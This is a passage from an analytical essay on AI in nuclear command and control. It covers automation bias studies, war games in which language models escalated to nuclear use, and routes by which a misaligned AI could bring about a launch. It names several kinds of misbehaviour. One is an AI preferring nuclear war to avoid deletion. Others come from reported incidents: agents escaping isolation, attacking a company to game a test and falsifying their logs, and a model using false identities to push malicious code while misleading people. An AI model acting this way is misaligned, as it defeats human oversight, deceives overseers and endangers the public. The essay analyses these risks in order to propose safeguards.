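The last row is the most useful for judging the danger, because the row above it includes trials in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The last row also adjusts for differences between the groups, such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. By this estimate, cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, and civilians nearly one time in five.

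Kahn and colleagues conclude that military education may protect officers from automation bias. That is plausible, but the difference may also reflect skill at the task. The civilians scored 52 percent in practice, about what they would have scored by guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap between cadets and civilians did remain after statistical adjustment for practice scores. Still, the cadets were better at the task and were earning course credit for taking part, so the experiment can't establish that their training in AI made the difference.

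Less reassuringly, the cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they read that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI system or a person made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and a tested system does deserve more trust in real life. In the experiment, though, the adviser's testing status was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Any AI system that reached a nuclear command post would also be described as extensively tested.

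Both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but that figure seems to include people who kept their first answer because the AI agreed with it. It is therefore weak evidence that officers would ignore a reliable AI, or that excessive distrust is far more common than excessive trust.

The cadets could see the aircraft for themselves, but an officer who reads that Russia is preparing an attack has nothing comparable to look at and may have only the summary. The experiment also covered only one half of automation bias. Its design could not test whether the cadets would miss something the adviser left out, and such omissions are the more likely problem in a one-minute briefing.

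More accurate software would not necessarily reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. When a system has been right many times, its users tend to stop checking its advice, so they can miss a rare error. Nuclear command is an extreme case, because officers may work with a system for an entire career without seeing it used in a real attack.

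Orders, like bias, can lead personnel to rely too heavily on AI. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedures. Training in critical thinking would not fix that.

### Language models in simulated crises

Automation bias would matter less if the advice were reliably cautious. Several research groups have therefore tested how language models act when put in charge of countries in simulated crises.

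Early results from 2024 were worrying. Rivera and colleagues had AI models run invented nations and found that most escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some built up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario altered their choices. AI companies have since replaced all the models in these studies.

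Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's move and announced an intention. They then secretly chose their actions at the same time, and these didn't have to match what they had announced. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

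Each model played six games against each of its two rivals and one against itself, which counts twice because the model played both sides. The table shows the share of these 14 results in which the model reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
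| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the tactical level in 95 percent of the games. All-out war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule turned a lesser nuclear action into a full attack.

The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when they were losing. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

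GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it reached the tactical level 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it always reached that level and won three-quarters of the games. Payne warns that a model that appears safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. When a model is used as an adviser, the person typing the request can change the advice without intending to. An aide who mentions that the president must decide in ten minutes may get a more aggressive recommendation.

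The true rates of nuclear use may be lower than the table suggests. Payne counts every action at or above a certain level as tactical nuclear use, but the levels above it include threats as well as strikes. In one game Claude described its strategic threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". If a model jumped straight to such a threat, Payne would apparently count that game as one in which it used a nuclear weapon.

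Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, came closer to testing advice by asking eight American and Chinese models to recommend a course of action for a named country. Experts in international relations wrote the 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

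In the escalation scenarios, each model could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers recommending a nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 percent for GLM, also Chinese. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but it also recommended doing nothing most often, in 58 percent.

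The most important finding for a commander is that the advice was unstable. All five answers to the same question agreed in only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that lets a model vary its wording and choices, and a stricter setting would make the answers more consistent but not better. A president who asked once would hear one confident recommendation and would not know that asking again might have produced a different one.

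The recommendations also depended on things other than the facts of the crisis. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response raised the rate for three models. Jensen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Touchent, in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Some differences between countries may make strategic sense, since North Korea's position is unlike America's, but it is hard to think of a strategic reason for the difference between languages.

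### From a war game to a briefing

The obvious objection to these studies is that nobody intends to let a language model make a president's decisions, and Payne agrees. In his games the model made the decision, whereas a real adviser would give a recommendation to somebody who could reject it. The games show how a model behaves when it controls nuclear weapons, but they show what it would advise a president only if it would recommend what it would have done itself.

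The set-up also strongly affects the results. In Payne's game, the side that takes the more aggressive action generally gains territory, and a large enough lead wins. A model that chose a milder action than it expected from its opponent had to explain why this was "strategically optimal", while a model that chose an equally or more aggressive one had to explain why it accepted the risk. One of the two leaders was described as unpredictable, dramatic and ambitious. A cautious human player might also learn to escalate under those rules.

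Payne answers part of this by pointing out that the three models behaved very differently under the same rules and descriptions, and that each kept its own style whichever side it played. He concludes that the Cold War setting can't have dictated their behaviour. That is a fair answer to the charge that the models were merely acting out a script, but the rules could still have made all three more violent without making them behave alike.

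GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, which allows a rough comparison. It reached the tactical nuclear level in 64 percent of its games in Payne's study. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, no model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9 percent of answers. Part of the gap arises because Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use on each turn would lead to it in roughly one game in four. The rest must come from other differences, such as the scoring, the deadlines, an opponent who fights back, and counting threats as use. Neither figure measures how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

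People also escalate. In a hypothetical scenario, more than a quarter of Americans supported killing 2 million civilians to shorten a war that their country could win anyway. A model that recommends nuclear use in 2 percent of crises might calm such people. Payne's study had no human players, so it can't show whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been under the same rules. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with people and found that the models could be more aggressive, but they used older models and a scenario without nuclear weapons.

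These objections weaken the claim that language models are especially prone to recommend nuclear war, but they do much less to weaken the finding that the models' advice is unstable. An adviser whose recommendation depends on chance, the wording of the question or the mention of a deadline is dangerous even if it is peaceful on average, because each nuclear crisis happens only once and the average does not help the people in it.

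Kahn and colleagues measured how people respond to advice about aircraft, and Payne and Jensen measured what models do in nuclear crises. None of these studies put experienced officers in a simulated nuclear crisis, gave half of them a hawkish AI adviser and the other half a cautious one, and compared the officers' decisions. That experiment would show how much a model's leanings affect human decisions.

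### What would show that a person decided

A government that promises human control could try to show that its commanders do more than approve what the machine recommends. The simplest evidence would be how often they reject the advice, but that number can mislead. Suppose that, in exercises, two commanders each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which the organisers have deliberately made 100 wrong. (The numbers are invented.)

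| Recommendations | Commander A rejects | Commander B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 900 sound ones | 90 | 20 |
| 100 wrong ones | 10 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Two commanders can reject the same share of an AI's advice, here a tenth, and still differ in how much their judgement adds. Commander A rejects good and bad recommendations at the same rate, which is no better than rejecting them at random. Commander B rejects most of the bad ones. The rejection rate for bad recommendations minus the rate for good ones measures what the commander adds, and it is zero for A and about 78 percentage points for B. Both commanders would equally satisfy the pledges of human control.

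Exercises of this kind would have to match the AI's real error rate. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, commanders will stay alert, but in service they might go years without seeing a mistake. At one error per hundred, it would take 3,000 recommendations to include thirty errors. Officers could work through that many in short tasks spread over several months, but hardly in full-scale nuclear exercises.

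A second kind of evidence would come from changing the AI's advice while keeping the facts the same. Organisers could give two groups of commanders identical intelligence and the same five options, but reverse the AI's ranking for one group. If both groups made the same choices, the ranking had little influence. If each group mostly chose its top-ranked option, the ranking had in effect determined the decision. A third group should get its ranking from a staff officer, because presidents also follow their human advisers. This comparison would show whether the AI had more influence than an officer in the same role.

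If commanders wrote down a preliminary judgement before seeing the AI's advice, any later change would help show how the advice influenced them. Horowitz and Kahn could measure automation bias only because every participant gave an answer first. The preliminary judgement is independent only if the facts behind it did not come through the same software, just as a second sensor does not provide an independent check if one model processes the data from both.

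Commanders' later explanations of their choices would be much weaker evidence. People are good at finding reasons for a decision after making it, and a commander who deferred to a machine may sincerely remember agreeing with it. Payne has the same problem with his models, whose stated reasoning may not have driven their actions.

No nuclear-armed state is known to have published results from tests like these, and secrecy would make publication difficult. After a real crisis, investigators would also find it hard to tell whether a president had weighed the software's recommendation and agreed with it or had simply approved it. Both would leave the same record unless somebody had noted the president's view before the recommendation arrived.

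## Could a misaligned AI bring about nuclear use without launch authority?

Bad advice from an AI system may be a simple error. A misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, might also mislead people because doing so serves its aims. Human-only launch authority would protect against such a system if this argument held:

1. Nuclear use requires a valid order.
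2. Only humans can issue a valid order.
3. Humans will issue one only for reasons that an AI cannot manufacture.
4. Therefore, a misaligned AI cannot bring about nuclear use.

Premises 1 and 2 establish only that no AI can launch nuclear weapons by itself. The Lima sentence and most of the bills in Congress address only that. The stronger conclusion also needs premise 3, which is about human judgement, not legal authority. An AI that tricked a president into ordering a nuclear strike would cause a nuclear war without anyone breaking the rules about who may order a strike.

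### Forged orders and human helpers

The premise that nuclear use requires a valid order is the most secure of the three. An American launch requires secret codes and then several trained people, and an AI system that has broken into an office network has neither. The premise is weaker for Perimeter, whose silo missiles would launch on a radio order without their crews. It could also weaken over time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that AI is a potent tool for undermining cyber defences and could pose new threats to command and control. Codes, crews and isolated equipment would still obstruct a forged order, provided that replacement equipment keeps the same protections.

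A misaligned AI might get around some of these barriers with human help. It could pay people, deceive them about whom they were working for, or find people who shared its aims. The two-person rule, staff screening and the division of codes among separate organisations all make this harder, because one recruit is not enough. These measures were built to stop spies and rogue officers, and an AI's accomplice is much like a spy. They would protect less well if the same AI persuaded several people at once. That would be a common-cause failure, in which a second officer adds almost no protection because the AI has compromised both.

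A government would be a more worrying accomplice. Rendall and colleagues quote researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a superintelligent AI could send copies of itself to governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain", promising to help them dominate the world. If such a government already had nuclear weapons, its leader could give a valid launch order without anyone else's agreement. The remaining barriers would be officers willing to refuse the order and the leader's fear of retaliation.

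### The pressure to automate

Human-only launch authority lasts only as long as governments insist on it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) makes the best case that they will. It argues that political leaders are too sure of their own judgement to hand over the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are even less likely to share power with a machine. It also argues that armed forces want AI for fast-moving conventional wars, whereas most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

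That is good evidence about what governments want now, although a military might not disclose its most secret projects. It is weaker evidence about what a frightened government would do. Rendall and colleagues think automated decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and point to the Soviet dead hand as a precedent. A leader might also automate a threat to make it more believable. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that even wars between smaller powers could make governments more likely to deploy misaligned systems or give them risky permissions. It acknowledges that the evidence for this is weaker than for the other dangers it examines.

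No AI seizes anything in these cases. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes AI systems as "invited" into decisions about war because of threats that the companies selling the tools may have exaggerated. A misaligned AI could gain such a role by performing well for years.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a scenario in which an AI already in a nuclear command system only pretends to share its operators' aims. It offers harmless-sounding justifications while its internal processes push towards authorising a launch, and the result is "de facto delegation" of the decision. The scenario does not explain how the AI could bring about a launch if the president declined to follow its advice. But it describes well how a state could formally keep a human in the loop after that human had stopped making the decisions.

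Leaders want to keep the launch decision for themselves, and American law and policy encourage them to. In peacetime, this political barrier is probably enough to keep launch authority with humans in every nuclear-armed state except perhaps Russia. Outsiders can't tell how Russia has set Perimeter, its retaliatory launch system.

### False evidence

The premise about reasons is much harder to defend, because machines have already given people false reasons for a nuclear launch by accident. In 1979 a simulated attack was mistaken for a real one, and in 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip produced false warnings. Officers caught both errors by checking the sensors directly, and in 1980 the reported missile numbers also looked wrong. A misaligned AI that wanted people to believe in a false attack would presumably make the numbers plausible.

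A misaligned AI could mislead a president by leaving a crucial report out of a briefing, without having to invent an attack. A fact-checker would find no false statements in the rest of the briefing.

False evidence can also influence a launch decision long before an alarm. AI Frontiers reports that AI-generated fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. Images on social media are far less persuasive than a warning from NORAD, and none has led to a missile launch. But they can change what a leader believes about a rival's intentions, and a leader who already expects an attack needs much less evidence to conclude that one has begun.

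Separate sensors are the remaining barrier, as long as their data reach people without passing through the same software. Human-only launch authority does not require keeping the data separate in this way.

### Persuasion

A misaligned AI might also argue for a nuclear strike, or for policies that make one likely. The best measurements of AI persuasion come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, British participants rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had been paid to research the issues and could win up to £1,000.

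The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved it another 4.6 points. Coaching helped the debaters only a little, but making the AI write at human speed and length eliminated its lead. Before that, it had averaged 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54.

A president's briefing before a launch decision is short and spoken. An adviser with one minute cannot overwhelm anyone with facts, so the experiments give little reason to think an AI would be unusually persuasive at the moment of launch. The experiments are more worrying for the years beforehand, when officials read long documents about what an adversary wants, whether to trust a new warning system and how quickly to respond to an attack. An AI that wrote many of those documents would be working under the conditions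 in which AI beat the debaters.

The participants were ordinary members of the public, and shifting their rating of a domestic policy by a dozen points is very different from persuading someone to start a nuclear war. The AI's lead was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. The barrier against persuasion is disagreement among well-informed people, such as officials from rival agencies, sceptical officers and advisers who have read different things.

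### A real crisis with an artificial cause

An AI could also give a state a genuine reason to use nuclear weapons. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a hypothetical in which a highly capable AI assigned to cyber defence interprets its job broadly and attacks any system it considers potentially hostile. If one of those systems belonged to a nuclear-armed rival's military, the rival would face a real attack, not one faked with forged sensor readings.

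In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe three ways in which AI development could undermine nuclear deterrence without any AI being misaligned. Swarms of autonomous weapons could knock out command centres or the nuclear weapons themselves. AI-based intelligence could find submarines and missiles that rely on being hidden. AI involvement in military decisions could make major wars more likely. An article in Lawfare treats whether one country's AI could disable another's arsenal as the most important strategic question about highly capable AI.

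The political scientist James Fearon is less worried, because he thinks countermeasures could protect an arsenal even against a superintelligent AI. But Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear can make a state quick to launch. A misaligned AI could therefore do harm just by convincing a government that its submarines were no longer safe.

Human-only authority protects least against this route. Comparing satellite and radar data would not help, since any attack they detected might be real. The remaining barriers are restraint and communication between governments. Communication might fail if a government did not know what its own AI had done. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of its agents' incidents "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them. A government unaware of its AI's actions could truthfully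 deny having ordered an attack, but its rival would have little reason to believe it.

The idea behind these scenarios dates back to at least 2018, when the World Economic Forum described a RAND paper's concern that computers might lead humans into "making devastating decisions". Premise 3 would fail in this way.

### What RAND tested

The American research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, described the method in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the climate, and left aside whether it would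 try.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises three routes to nuclear war that the RAND team considered. A government could deliberately put AI into the chain of decisions. An AI could deceive the people in charge, either with "soft" disinformation about an adversary's politics or with "hard" deception using manipulated technical data. Or it could gain unauthorised control, most likely through computer networks rather than physical means.

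The team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons, mainly for physical reasons. Even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the explosions would not reach everyone, because people are too numerous and too spread out. Burning the most fuel-rich places would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. Vermeer still thought the result would be "cataclysmic".

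The RAND study's argument about ash and farmland assumes that the AI has already launched every nuclear weapon, so it is not evidence that launch safeguards would hold. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, points out in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the full report treats deception and unauthorised control as serious nuclear risks, and discounts them only because a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

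The Observatory also objects that killing everyone is the wrong test, because an AI could take control of a population by killing very few people. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of nine million that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150. The analogy is loose, since the German army had also invaded the country, but the point is right. It applies even more strongly here, where the question is whether an AI could bring about any nuclear use.

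RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction. Most of them are unnecessary for nuclear use.

| RAND's requirement for extinction | Would an AI need it to bring about nuclear use? |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | No. It could have another aim, or provoke a war by accident |
| Control of key physical systems, such as the means of launch | Not if people with authority give the order |
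| The ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | Usually, but not if its actions start a real crisis |
| The ability to keep running without humans | No, unless it wants to outlast the war |

Vermeer's reassurance that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident therefore does not apply to a nuclear launch. The false alarms of the Cold War were accidents, and any of them could have ended in a launch if officers had been less careful.

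### Would an AI want a nuclear war?

RAND set motive aside, but motive affects how likely any of this is. AI Impacts, a research group, published an essay arguing that an AI which killed all humans would probably doom itself. AI systems run on electricity from grids that people operate and repair. Their chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Each step depends on a few key firms, and much of the knowledge is in engineers' heads. An AI could learn to do all this itself, but it would have to practise first, and people would notice it building chip factories more easily than lying.

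The argument that an AI has reason to spare the people who maintain its hardware applies less directly to nuclear war, because many people would survive. But a nuclear war would still be very risky for a system that needed working power stations in several countries. An AI with long-term aims therefore has a selfish reason to avoid nuclear war, at least until robots can maintain its hardware.

The essay acknowledges that an AI might not have long-term aims, and that some people choose murder-suicide. One commenter complained that it overstated the AI's difficulties by not considering them from the AI's perspective. The AI's dependence on power grids is also only a temporary protection.

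An AI's motive changes if it expects people to shut it down. Suppose, for simplicity, that it cares only about continuing to run. Let *p* be its chance of surviving if it does nothing, and *q* its chance of surviving a nuclear war. It prefers war only if *q* is greater than *p*. If *q* is 2 percent and its developers are happy with it, so that *p* is 95 percent, it has no reason to start a war. If it then learns that they plan to delete it and *p* falls to 1 percent, it prefers war. Rendall and colleagues describe a version of this as a security dilemma. Humans fear that AI will gain power over them, the AI expects them to try to shut it down, and both may have an incentive to strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate.

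A good reply is that an AI would hardly ever have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war. Rendall and colleagues list other options, including spreading copies of itself over the internet, persuading people to leave it on, and stealing information to bargain with. An AI clever enough to engineer a nuclear war would probably have better odds with one of these. It might also gain more from threatening a war than from starting one, though a threat would reveal the AI.

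Rivalry between countries is another possible motive. An AI devoted to one country's victory might favour a first strike if it believed the other side was about to gain a permanent advantage. Deterrence is usually expected to prevent this, since retaliation would destroy the country the AI served. That threat would work on an AI that valued the people and cities at risk, but not on one that still sought its country's victory and no longer cared whether its people survived.

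All these arguments assume that the AI has weighed up a nuclear war. The cyber-defence system in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* has not, so self-interest would not stop it, and it might start a war that would destroy it while doing what it took to be its job.

### What AI agents did in July 2026

Two incidents from July 2026 show how AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) behave when they exceed their permissions. In the larger one, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking problems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident on OpenAI's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

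The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that a flaw in the test made impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. They also worked out how to falsify records of their own actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the records they evaluated.

The attack was also pointless. Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answers, but they did not use it because they believed the scorer would check how they had got the answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check. This case counts against relying on an AI's self-interest to prevent a war, because the agents did serious harm due to a mistaken belief about their own situation.

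In the other incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was taking a hacking test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports that it tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but vigilant people stopped it. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, but it used false identities to submit and endorse the code, emailed the person in charge to press for approval, and falsely reassured a user who asked questions.

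Neither incident involved a nuclear system or anything like one. The agents were taking hacking tests, so their hacking is unsurprising, and they reached other organisations through computer connections that a missile crew's equipment does not have. No agent showed any sign of trying to start a war. The incidents are very weak evidence that an AI could forge a launch order.

These cases are better evidence about premise 3. When a human gatekeeper stood between Mythos 5 and its goal, it tried to manipulate the gatekeeper. Its failure is encouraging, but software maintainers can read the code and take as long as they like, while a president with seven minutes to decide can do neither. The OpenAI case also shows that systems described as isolated may not be, and that agents may tamper with the records investigators would use. After the investigation, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is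 getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee to contain their agents during tests.

### A safeguard that works without trust

Unlike almost every other protection against misaligned AI, human-only launch authority does not require anyone to know whether the AI is misaligned. That is very hard to find out, because many different aims can produce the same good behaviour in training, and Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced systems can often tell when people are testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. A missile that stays in its silo until two officers turn their keys is safe from a misaligned AI, an aligned one that has made a mistake, and one that a hacker has taken over.

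The rule also applies to AI that the military uses for its own defence. If an air force installed AI software to look for intruders on its networks and misjudged the software's goals, it could still be sure that the software could not order a launch. A government gives up little by adopting the rule, and can do so without settling the scientific arguments about how to align AI.

This advantage applies to premises 1 and 2 but not premise 3. People cannot do all the work of detecting forged data, fake video and network intruders by hand. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long records to examine, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI. Officers facing a missile warning would have minutes and would depend even more on their software.

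If the software that checks the evidence is misaligned, or shares a blind spot with the AI it is meant to catch, a president may be told that false evidence is genuine. Whether the president's reasons are sound then depends on whether a particular AI is trustworthy, and human-only launch authority was supposed to make that irrelevant.

How bad this is depends on what people allow the software to do. If it can only cast doubt on a warning, a misaligned detector might make a president ignore a real attack. The United States could then lose its missiles in silos, but not its submarines at sea. If the software can also confirm a warning, it could help start a war.

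## Measures that would extend human control beyond the launch order

Most proposals for closing the gaps in human control would leave the president's launch authority unchanged and alter other parts of the process, such as the equipment that reports an attack or the time available to judge the report. A government could adopt many of them by itself. Those that need an agreement with a rival are much harder, because satellites cannot verify what software the rival uses.

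### Finding out where the AI is

A government needs to know where AI is used in its nuclear forces to keep people in control of it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) therefore wants every nuclear-armed state to hold fail-safe reviews that cover AI. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of nuclear and related systems, meant to make accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons as unlikely as possible. In a 1992 fail-safe review, Jeane Kirkpatrick's committee recommended locking up the submarine captain's key.

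In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams explained why AI calls for a new kind of review. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can adequately test a technology. Williams thinks all three assumptions may now be false. Commercial firms develop AI largely outside government control. Their engineers generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. AI is also entering nuclear weapons systems through intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, so a review of only the launch equipment would miss it.

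Such a review could find common-cause failures that nobody else can see. Suppose a commander checks a satellite warning against an intelligence summary, and the same AI model has processed both. The office that runs the satellites and the office that writes the summaries might each know only about its own software.

Reviews are also politically easy because, as NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* points out, each state can conduct its own without negotiating with anyone. They mainly require time from experts who understand both AI and nuclear operations and have the necessary security clearances, and there are probably few such people. A government can ignore a review's recommendations, or keep them so secret that outsiders can't tell whether it acted on them. A review every few years would quickly go out of date because AI companies replace their models every few months. Reviewers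 would need to re-examine a system whenever its model changed.

### One chain without AI

In his July 2026 speech, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association proposed that AI used in early warning should remain "physically disconnected from nuclear launch authority". This would stop a hacked or misaligned warning system from launching weapons by itself, but it would not stop a person from believing a false alert and acting on it.

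To guard against that, a state could keep one complete warning chain free of AI, from the sensor to the commander's display. Officers at Strategic Air Command had something similar in June 1980, when data directly from the sensors showed that the missiles on the NORAD feed were false.

The AI-free chain would probably give more false alarms than one with AI, but if the two chains were independent, an alarm from both would still be strong evidence of an attack. In the earlier example of a calm hour, two alarms through one shared model meant only about a 9 percent chance of a real attack. Suppose instead that AI processes the satellite data, while the radar data goes through older, independent software that gives ten times as many false alarms, or one every 10,000 hours. In 10 billion hours, both chains would give a false alarm in the same hour about 10 times, and both would detect 980 real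 attacks. Two alarms together would therefore mean a 99 percent chance of attack. Even if the older software gave a hundred times as many false alarms as the AI, the chance would be about 91 percent.

A state could also keep one communication path to the crews free of AI. AI might still route messages around damage on the other paths, but crews would receive a second copy of any order over the AI-free path. This would make it harder for an AI system to forge or alter an order.

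A separate warning chain without AI needs its own equipment, spare parts and training, which will look like waste in every year without a crisis. Commanders also need a rule for what to do when the two chains disagree. If they wait whenever the AI-free chain detects nothing, they may lose the missiles in their silos to a real attack that it missed. A country with missile submarines at sea can accept that risk more easily than one without them.

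"Free of AI" is also hard to define. Herbert Lin stresses in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) that machine learning is another way of programming a computer, so it could be used anywhere in the nuclear forces that computers are. A workable rule might ban any component that learned its behaviour from data. But programmers could still use an AI coding assistant, which might introduce the same flaw into both chains.

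### How reliable is reliable enough

Saltini and Pan proposed in War on the Rocks in December 2024 that states set a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear launch. They took the idea from civil nuclear power, where regulators can set a safety target and leave operators to show how they meet it. American regulators, for example, use a benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The Pentagon similarly limits the chance of a premature detonation.

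Such a limit would cover the whole chain, including the warning and advice that most pledges and bills leave out. It would also apply equally to people and machines, so AI that prevented false alarms would help a state meet it, but an officer who approved whatever appeared on the screen would not help.

It is hard to show that a system meets the limit. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. By this rule, some 80 years without an accidental nuclear launch show only that the risk is below about 4 percent a year. Showing by experience alone that the risk is below one in a million a year would take about three million years without one.

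Reactor engineers get around this by measuring how often each pump and valve fails and calculating the risk for the whole plant, which requires knowing which failures are independent. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that no model captures the whole of nuclear command. He considers exercises crucial but insufficient. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) adds that AI trained on data from other crises may misread the signals in a nuclear one, so good results in peacetime would not show that it would perform well in a nuclear crisis.

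A numerical limit would therefore work better for rejecting systems than for approving them. It takes millions of trials to show that a system is extremely safe, but a few hundred can show that it is not. Jensen and colleagues asked language models the same question only five times and found that the models' advice in escalating crises was usually inconsistent.

*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, from the Federation of American Scientists, calls for something less ambitious, a framework for assessing the risks of AI in nuclear command, where some uses could be stabilising and others highly destabilising. Such a framework could require testing without committing anyone to a number they could not prove.

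### More time to decide

Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to abandon plans that call for prompt retaliation. The United States would give up launch on warning, and a president who received a report of an attack would wait to see whether any warheads landed.

Waiting to see whether the reported missiles arrive is the only check that exposes every false report, however convincing. It works even if one AI model has processed all the sensor data or a misaligned AI has made up the attack. A president who planned to wait would also have less reason to rely on a one-minute briefing.

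A president who promised to wait could break the promise under pressure. A firmer commitment would be to remove the launch-on-warning options from the war plans, or to change the missiles so that crews needed hours to prepare them. The most drastic step would be to scrap the silo missiles. Lin writes that eliminating forces vulnerable to a first strike would "obviously" reduce the risk from false warnings, though he takes no position on whether the United States should do it.

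The military drawback is that a real attack might destroy the land-based missiles before they could fire, though not the submarines at sea. Defenders of the present policy argue that an enemy is less likely to attack silos that may be empty when its warheads arrive, and Congress has mostly taken their side.

A government that gave up launch on warning without protecting its commanders and communications might be tempted to build something like Perimeter. More time would also do little to correct a false belief built up over months. If AI-written intelligence reports had convinced a president that a rival was preparing for war, waiting half an hour for warheads that never came might not change the president's mind.

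### A second official's consent

The two-person rule applies to everyone in the American nuclear chain except the president. In 2018 the political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman proposed in *Foreign Affairs* that, before a first strike, the defence secretary should certify that the order was genuine and the attorney general that it was legal. Other proposals would require the agreement of the vice president or congressional leaders. A bill from Senator Markey and Representative Lieu goes further and would require Congress to declare war and expressly authorise the strike.

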